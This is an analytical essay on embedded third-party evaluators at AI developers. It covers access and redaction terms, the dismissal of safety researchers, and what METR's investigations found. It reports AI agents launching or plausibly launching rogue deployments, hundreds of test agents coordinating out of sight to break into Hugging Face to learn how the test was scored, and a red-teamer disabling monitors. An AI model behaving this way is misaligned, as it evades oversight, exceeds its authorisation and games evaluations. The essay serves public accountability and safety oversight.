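- The developer doesn't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings, by suing them or otherwise, and their funding doesn't depend on what they find.

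Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. The redaction clause is also looser than it looks, because a developer can describe most of what it knows about training models as intellectual property. How much it can redact therefore depends largely on who decides which interests are "critical".

### The negotiations over publication

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals.

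According to the sources, Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

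These replies are consistent with much of what the sources described. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and redacting it is real, since a company that can only redact can't suppress a conclusion just because it dislikes it. But the distinction matters little if the company can redact the evidence for the conclusion as "confidential".

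METR published its own proposals the day after the Reuters story. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and to let evaluators publish promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, Mother Jones reported, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code, similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

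### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits.

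The first two exclusions are ordinary, since other people have rights in customer data and most companies would protect their lawyers' advice. Excluding architecture is more worrying, because a model's design can affect whether it reasons in words that people can read, and reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a model misbehaving. METR might learn of a change to the design from the model's outputs, but it would be better to hear about it from the engineers.

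CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the three tiers that Anthropic is creating:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge | None named |
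| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review is done. Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, are at an early stage and have narrower terms than METR's. Readers therefore don't learn much from an announcement that a company has an "embedded evaluator" unless the company also says what the evaluator can read and publish.

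Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Accounts differ on which categories of information can be redacted. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged material and architecture, but CNA and Infobae say METR doesn't see any of the three. If they are right, the redaction list presumably covers something else as well, because METR could hardly publish what it had never seen. Information about computing power and training is a likely candidate, since Anthropic's post describes both as commercially sensitive.

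Gyges argued a month before the terms came out that METR couldn't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. The promise not to veto publication partly answers this, because METR can now publish criticism without the company's permission. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but bank examiners can give orders and METR still can't. Even METR's ability to enforce its publication rights in court depends on the wording of its contract, not on the blog post.

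### What a redaction notice is worth

METR had already shown how an evaluator can report on redactions without revealing the redacted text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR counted five redactions and assessed each. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR thought the labels broadly appropriate but noted that one passage was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. The fifth label cited public safety, and METR would have added operational security as a reason. It judged that publishing the passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it qualified this judgment for part of one redaction.

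That helps readers, who learn that the gaps are small and get the opinion of someone who has read the missing text.

For its November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR gave the company a full version of about 100 pages. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. By his account, Anthropic could redact anything it wanted, while METR could describe its level of access in general terms, disclose that redactions existed, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

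The investigation had been going on for months, so it may have followed older terms than those of 15 October. It also covered unusually sensitive material, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods and how the company uses its computing power. A competitor would learn a lot from the full report. Even so, readers who are told that most of the best evidence is missing learn only how far they have to trust METR. Ajeya Cotra's hope that outside scientists could debate the evidence isn't realistic for a report like this one.

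Even if the public can't read the missing pages, others could. Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing audits in redacted form and giving the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the November report. A standing duty to give such reports to a public agency would be more reliable than a subpoena.

An earlier arrangement at OpenAI was much more restrictive. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in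 future. Under those terms, readers can't tell whether the worst finding was removed from the summary, so the right to disclose redactions is probably the most important of METR's conditions.

Formal rights don't remove the pressure on an evaluator to be tactful. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face break-in, and said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from what OpenAI had redacted. But they also said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. METR made similar compromises in a pilot assessment of several companies earlier in the year. It disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies, and called for clearer standards on disclosure. Such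 comparisons would have been very useful to readers who want to know which company is most dangerous.

### Preventing leaks, and what it costs

Developers have the same reason to worry about embedded evaluators as about supervisors who rotate between firms, since both remember what they have seen. Companies and evaluators have discussed or tried several ways to address this.

A company can have an employee watch the evaluators at work. OpenAI's staff accompanied both researchers during the July and August pilot, and Reuters reported that observers were under discussion for later arrangements. An observer can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen. But employees speak less freely with a colleague listening, and the company learns which problems the evaluators are pursuing. A constant escort would also be hard to reconcile with METR's request for private interviews.

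Developers can also insist that evaluators use company computers. In the pilot, the devices never left OpenAI's premises. This sensibly protects code and weights, but evaluators may not be able to use their own analysis tools. They also can't keep copies of the evidence, which could matter if the company later disputes what they saw.

A clean room is a stricter version of the same idea. Evaluators study the material in a controlled room or on an isolated computer, and someone checks whatever they take out. This works well for a fixed set of documents but less well for a live investigation, in which an evaluator may need to follow a lead through several systems in an afternoon. If the developer does the checking, it sees the evaluator's notes before her colleagues do.

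Clean teams come from company mergers. Two competitors planning to merge may need to compare prices or customer lists before they can lawfully share them, so a small separate group studies both sets and reports only summaries. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive information on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The rest of the team then has to accept their conclusions without checking the reasoning, so a mistake by those few members could easily reach the final report.

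The companies have also discussed barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. This comes closest to addressing the fear about what evaluators remember, but it would be hard for a small organisation to staff. The six evaluators at Anthropic are a fifth of METR's staff of about 30, and separate teams of that size at four developers would take 24 people. The evaluators would also be unable to compare companies directly. A ban lasting only as long as the assignment would still allow some comparison later, but it would protect the developer less.

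METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that staff refer to an unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming the developer even among people who know it. Each evaluation has a separate copy of METR's code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. These measures take relatively little effort, but they prevent other METR staff from catching errors.

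Constant observers seem the least worthwhile of these measures, because they interfere most with the conversations that make embedding useful and can't make an evaluator forget what they have learned. Company devices and a limit on simultaneous work would address most of the risk.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Rules about confidential information also affect the employees who talk to evaluators. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the company had parted with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

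Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

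Korbak thought he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three fired employees wrote a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that the firings had frightened their former colleagues.

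OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but didn't explain it. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, renews a promise to embed outside assessors.

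Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information, or the policy may have been a pretext, as the researchers claim. But the Journal's sources and the two researchers agree that communication with an outside organisation was part of the dispute. Other employees could reasonably conclude that talking to an evaluator is risky unless they know exactly what they may share.

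The retaliation clause in the evaluators' September letter protects only evaluators, not the employees who talk to them, and SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover reports to evaluators. Anthropic gives its employees standing permission to treat METR staff like colleagues, which is better because they don't have to guess what the general rule allows. A good agreement would also protect employees who rely on such permission in good faith, and would have someone outside the employee's management decide whether a disclosure broke the rules.

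### OpenAI's agreements, and the other developers

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, which differ considerably:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
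- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two have preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can use only the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones.
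- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, will help monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's.

Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports that describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

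Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that her team switched off a monitor for a week, for example, Apollo might be able to verify this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule prevents one employee's mistake from becoming an official finding, and a series of refusals would make OpenAI look bad. But some of the most useful things that employees know, such as which warnings their managers ignored, may not appear in any log.

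OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Mother Jones reported that many AI researchers thought the arrangements fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but made the same criticism. He noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

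The agreements still improve on the July and August pilot. Apollo can discuss redactions, and its team is larger and will stay much longer. Critics may come to see the first phase as a cautious start if later phases give evaluators access to more of the company. If OpenAI keeps choosing which employees and training runs they can examine, their reviews will be deep but narrow.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the same accord, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it. None of the three appears to have announced an embedded evaluator by December 2026. METR's earlier study of monitoring covered Google and Meta, so both have some experience of giving outsiders non-public information. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum cited posts by Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as support for embedding evaluators, but neither company has published terms to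 compare with Anthropic's.

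## What evaluators with deep access found

In 2026, outside evaluators carried out three investigations with far more access than a pre-release test allows. METR studied AI agents in use at four developers. In August, METR and Redwood Research reported on the break-in at Hugging Face. From August to October, METR measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

The evaluators learned a lot that they couldn't have learned from outside. Readers can check some of their findings much more fully than others, and the most important conclusion has the least published evidence.

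### AI agents inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents working inside an AI company could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might launch copies of itself on the company's servers and disguise them as ordinary jobs.

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use in the public report.

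METR sorted its evidence into "means" (the harmful actions an agent could take), "motive" (whether it might attempt them) and "opportunity" (whether an attempt could get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one highly robust, so a company that took strong measures against it could probably have stopped it. METR did not claim that any agent had started such a deployment.

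Some of the most direct evidence about opportunity came from the METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, in a project an Anthropic employee had set up separately. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's June progress report (2026). But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and METR thinks they would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had.

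METR inferred that the models of the time would find it very hard to evade the monitors, because a model does much of its planning in text that a monitor can read. That seems right as long as models need to plan in readable text and don't learn to disguise it. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitors more successfully in some tests, which suggests that the inference may already be out of date. The inference was also based on one company's systems.

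The terms were better than in some of METR's earlier work, for which companies had to approve certain reports before publication. This time METR gave them a week's notice by sending a draft, and made only minor edits and additions in response. But each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR said the report noted every redaction it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, but it didn't mention the others.

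A company could also leave the pilot unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its information. Four companies evidently stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. The option to leave probably also affected how hard METR pushed. METR acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. This describes the pilot fairly, though the commenter knew about the problem only because METR had disclosed it.

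Outsiders can check part of METR's case because it draws on tests of public models, system cards and other published research, and another group could repeat some of that work. But nobody outside can check how the four companies monitored their agents, and where METR anonymised a fact, readers can't tell which company it concerns. The evidence on opportunity is therefore the hardest to verify, although it was the main reason for seeking inside access.

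METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability.

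METR published its report on the incident on 26 August, according to the list in its *Featured Research*. METR investigated what the agents had done, why, and how they had worked together, which is a narrower question than whether OpenAI had run the test responsibly.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

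The researchers handed so much of the analysis to AI agents because they had too much material to read themselves. Even if all three had worked on all six days, each would have had to read nearly 4,000 messages and files a day, not counting the transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Securing the answer key therefore might not prevent such attacks, because agents looking for information about the scoring might target any system that seems to contain it.

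The finding about motive is less certain than the message counts because it depends on interpreting the agents' reasoning. The researchers had left much of their analysis to AI agents that they didn't fully trust. METR was suitably cautious, writing only that this seemed to be the main motive.

The agents don't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started them. But hundreds of them worked together on something OpenAI hadn't authorised, and the company took about a week to connect them with the attack. METR's warning in May about the following months looks reasonable in hindsight.

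OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident, and Redwood Research published a separate one on the same day as METR, according to Fortune. Readers can look for contradictions between the accounts, but together they are weaker evidence than several independent sources would be, because the agents' messages to one another were in OpenAI's records. OpenAI could also redact METR's and Redwood's findings.

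Readers can still verify more about this case than about the other two investigations, because there was a victim. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own systems and announced it before OpenAI had identified the culprit, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI to know that the break-in happened.

A breach inside the developer has no such witness. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, links to a brief OpenAI report about a breach of the company's own research infrastructure during evaluations called ExploitGym. The breach happened on 19 July, a day before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. The public knows about the 19 July breach because OpenAI chose to describe it.

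### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

In the third investigation, evaluators examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. If AI systems substantially speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before safeguards are ready.

The work was separate from the arrangement under which six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said the company began the process with METR earlier in the year, well before it promised to admit embedded evaluators (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

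METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The company gave them data of a kind that developers rarely show anyone, much of which Mowshowitz lists:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
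- the history of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models;
- the computing power used for training in different areas;
- staff numbers, and which people were responsible for which advances;
- spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research they did on their own.

The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring acceleration. The researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR probably couldn't have understood the data without them, but their help makes its conclusions somewhat less independent.

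#### How the index works

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI created the original to solve a practical problem. No single test can track progress for years, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. The index combines many tests by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test on the same scale. In simplified form, the expected score is

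score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* describes how sharply scores rise as models get better. If capability equals difficulty, the model is expected to score 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the test's difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above about 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

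The points are on an arbitrary scale, so a gain of 10 doesn't mean that a model is 10% better at anything. METR therefore compared growth rates, and found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15. In a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

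Several other estimates circulated along with the 1.9, and they answer different questions:

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier one | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | Includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Allows for statistical uncertainty, assuming the method is sound |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 | Changes the choices METR made in its analysis |
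| Models from all developers | 1.4 | Adds other companies' models to the data |
| Anthropic's figure for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but possibly 1.3 or 3 | Takes account of all the evidence, including what readers can't see |

The 1.4 is the hardest of these to reconcile with the headline estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations: the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR didn't settle which was right, and a reader who trusted the broader dataset could reasonably prefer a lower estimate. The bottom of the range, 1.1, would mean hardly any acceleration.

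The models that Anthropic hadn't released made a large difference to the evidence about the pace of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used codenames for them. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

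#### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that growth in Anthropic's training compute had not sped up enough to explain why its models were improving faster, though Anthropic could still be using more compute every year.

METR guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Non-AI factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff also told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and did not yet contribute much on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

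Ruling out compute doesn't show that AI was mostly responsible, because Anthropic might also have hired better people, found a few unusually good training methods or improved how it chose experiments. METR had data on some of these, but Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so readers can't see how METR reached the conclusion that it was mostly AI.

In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

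An example with invented numbers illustrates the second reason. Suppose AI makes staff 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and doesn't help with the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 45 days plus 55/12, or about 50 days. The company is only twice as fast, even though employees who reported a 12-fold speedup were right about most of their work.

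Employees may also be wrong about their own speed. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers using the AI tools of the time took 19% longer to finish their tasks, but believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. This shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, though the tools have improved too much since then for the result to show that AI is slowing down Anthropic's researchers.

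In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower answers about value than any other group, and METR suspects that the staff had the earlier findings in mind.

#### METR's doubts

METR described several weaknesses in its own estimate. The index covers tasks that a computer can easily score, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work. If progress was unusually slow in the starting period, 2023 to 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. The estimate could also prove too low for later years if AI takes over more of the research. According to NDTV, members of METR's team disagreed on some points but settled on a doubling.

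METR found no sign that a lack of ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. That is a good reason to discount the finding, since more information might have changed METR's view again.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends generally overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about their internal use of AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts had predicted. Naam hardly discusses Anthropic because it hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

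His criticism doesn't refute METR's estimate, which METR explicitly limited to well-specified tasks. Models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks but much more slowly on messy ones. Research is often messy, though, so his criticism weakens the argument that faster benchmark progress means research will soon speed itself up.

### When most of the evidence is missing

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the best evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

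Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish added that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other companies a roadmap, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the costs.

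The roadmap argument is serious. If a particular use of AI agents doubles the speed of research, publishing the details could help every competitor within weeks. But it is a much weaker reason not to show the evidence to a government agency or a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms. It also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much to protect its lead.

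METR acknowledged that readers couldn't assess the evidence for themselves and would have to depend on METR's judgement more than was ideal for questions of this importance. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the dependence a bigger problem than it would be if METR were reporting a single clear measurement, because another competent group might look at the same evidence and disagree.

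Critics disagree about the redactions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions if the alternative was no report. He also suspects that METR's case is stronger than the one it could publish, since the public version rests on the evidence that Anthropic left in. That may be true, but readers can't confirm it, so it gives them little reason to trust the verdict more.

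dprkay shows how far an outsider can get. With the help of an AI model, he redrew METR's chart of index scores in several ways, for example without trend lines or with only the public models. He thought the data fitted another explanation quite well. Progress might have jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger model, and then continued at about 1.63 times the earlier pace. He agreed that METR had good grounds for rejecting a jump alone.

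He also noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and scored within 1.7 points of them, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. He took each pair to be different versions of the same underlying model. If so, the chart contains fewer independent data points than it seems to.

So a reader can dispute the shape of the curve but can't test METR's explanation for it. Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence about the most disputable claim, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

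There are still some indirect reasons to believe METR. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming its own view. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though this is weaker evidence than it appears because Anthropic and METR were looking at the same data. Anthropic also had mixed incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that it was improving its models twice as fast. But the finding also suggested that the company might have crossed one of its own safety thresholds, which it would presumably rather not hear from an outsider.

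On balance, it seems reasonable to believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI has contributed a good deal. The doubling is a best guess, and the 80% figure is much less certain.

### The disagreement over the August Risk Report

During those months, METR also reviewed the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which is one of a series that Anthropic publishes periodically.

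In May, METR (2026) wrote that the equivalent section of Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people are bad at judging such things. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

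Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how much new and sometimes alarming information the company chose to disclose. He approved on the condition that Anthropic wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

METR could check the public version against a private one, which Anthropic had given it along with the other internal data. According to Brinsa, the public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more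 informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR, unlike Anthropic, thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR wrote that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

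"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but METR later put the plausible range for Anthropic's acceleration at roughly 1.3 to 3, which is too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Someone has to decide which side of the line an ambiguous result falls on, and Anthropic decided in its own favour. Karnofsky had described the pressure to do this when he explained why the company dropped its pledge to pause.

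The disagreement matters even though both sides thought the risk was low, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be crossed while there is still time to prepare. A company that waits until it is certain loses some of that time. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than the review. After reading her colleagues' acceleration report and Anthropic's scaling policy, she wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

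This disagreement is probably the best example so far of what deep access can achieve. Someone with only the public report could not have known that the private one was more equivocal. To discover and report this, METR needed only both documents and permission to describe the difference, not a breakthrough in understanding neural networks. The disagreement also gives readers a reason to take the redactions in the acceleration report seriously, because when METR checked one public summary, it found the summary more reassuring than the evidence supported.

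McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". He said it would cover the speed of progress inside the company, where Anthropic stood in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new measures to strengthen safety and security. The analysis could settle whether Anthropic accepts that it has crossed the threshold, but it would help much less in determining whether METR is right about the causes unless Anthropic also releases some of the evidence it removed or lets a second outside group examine that evidence.

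## Who appoints and pays the evaluator

Readers have to take METR's word for much of its November report, because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence. It is therefore fair to ask whether METR had anything to lose by displeasing Anthropic. People in AI use the word "independent" loosely, but it covers four separate questions:

1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who can dismiss the evaluator or end its access?
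4. What other business or personal ties does the evaluator have with the developer?

An evaluator can be independent in one way but not in another. A charity that takes no money from a company may still lose access if it annoys the company, and a civil servant may report to a minister who badly wants AI companies to invest.

### Accenture, METR and the government institutes

Anthropic chose Accenture for embedded evaluation and pays for the work directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. The terms for ending the agreement aren't public, but a client can usually decline to renew a contract.

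Accenture does a lot of other business with Anthropic. It runs a joint business group with the company and is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A harsh report could therefore put this other business at risk, as well as the evaluation fee. Accenture plans to do similar work for other AI developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. That would make it less dependent on Anthropic, but a reputation for harshness might then lose it work at several companies.

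Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the partnership. It said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, but that it was itself paying Accenture because the work was urgent.

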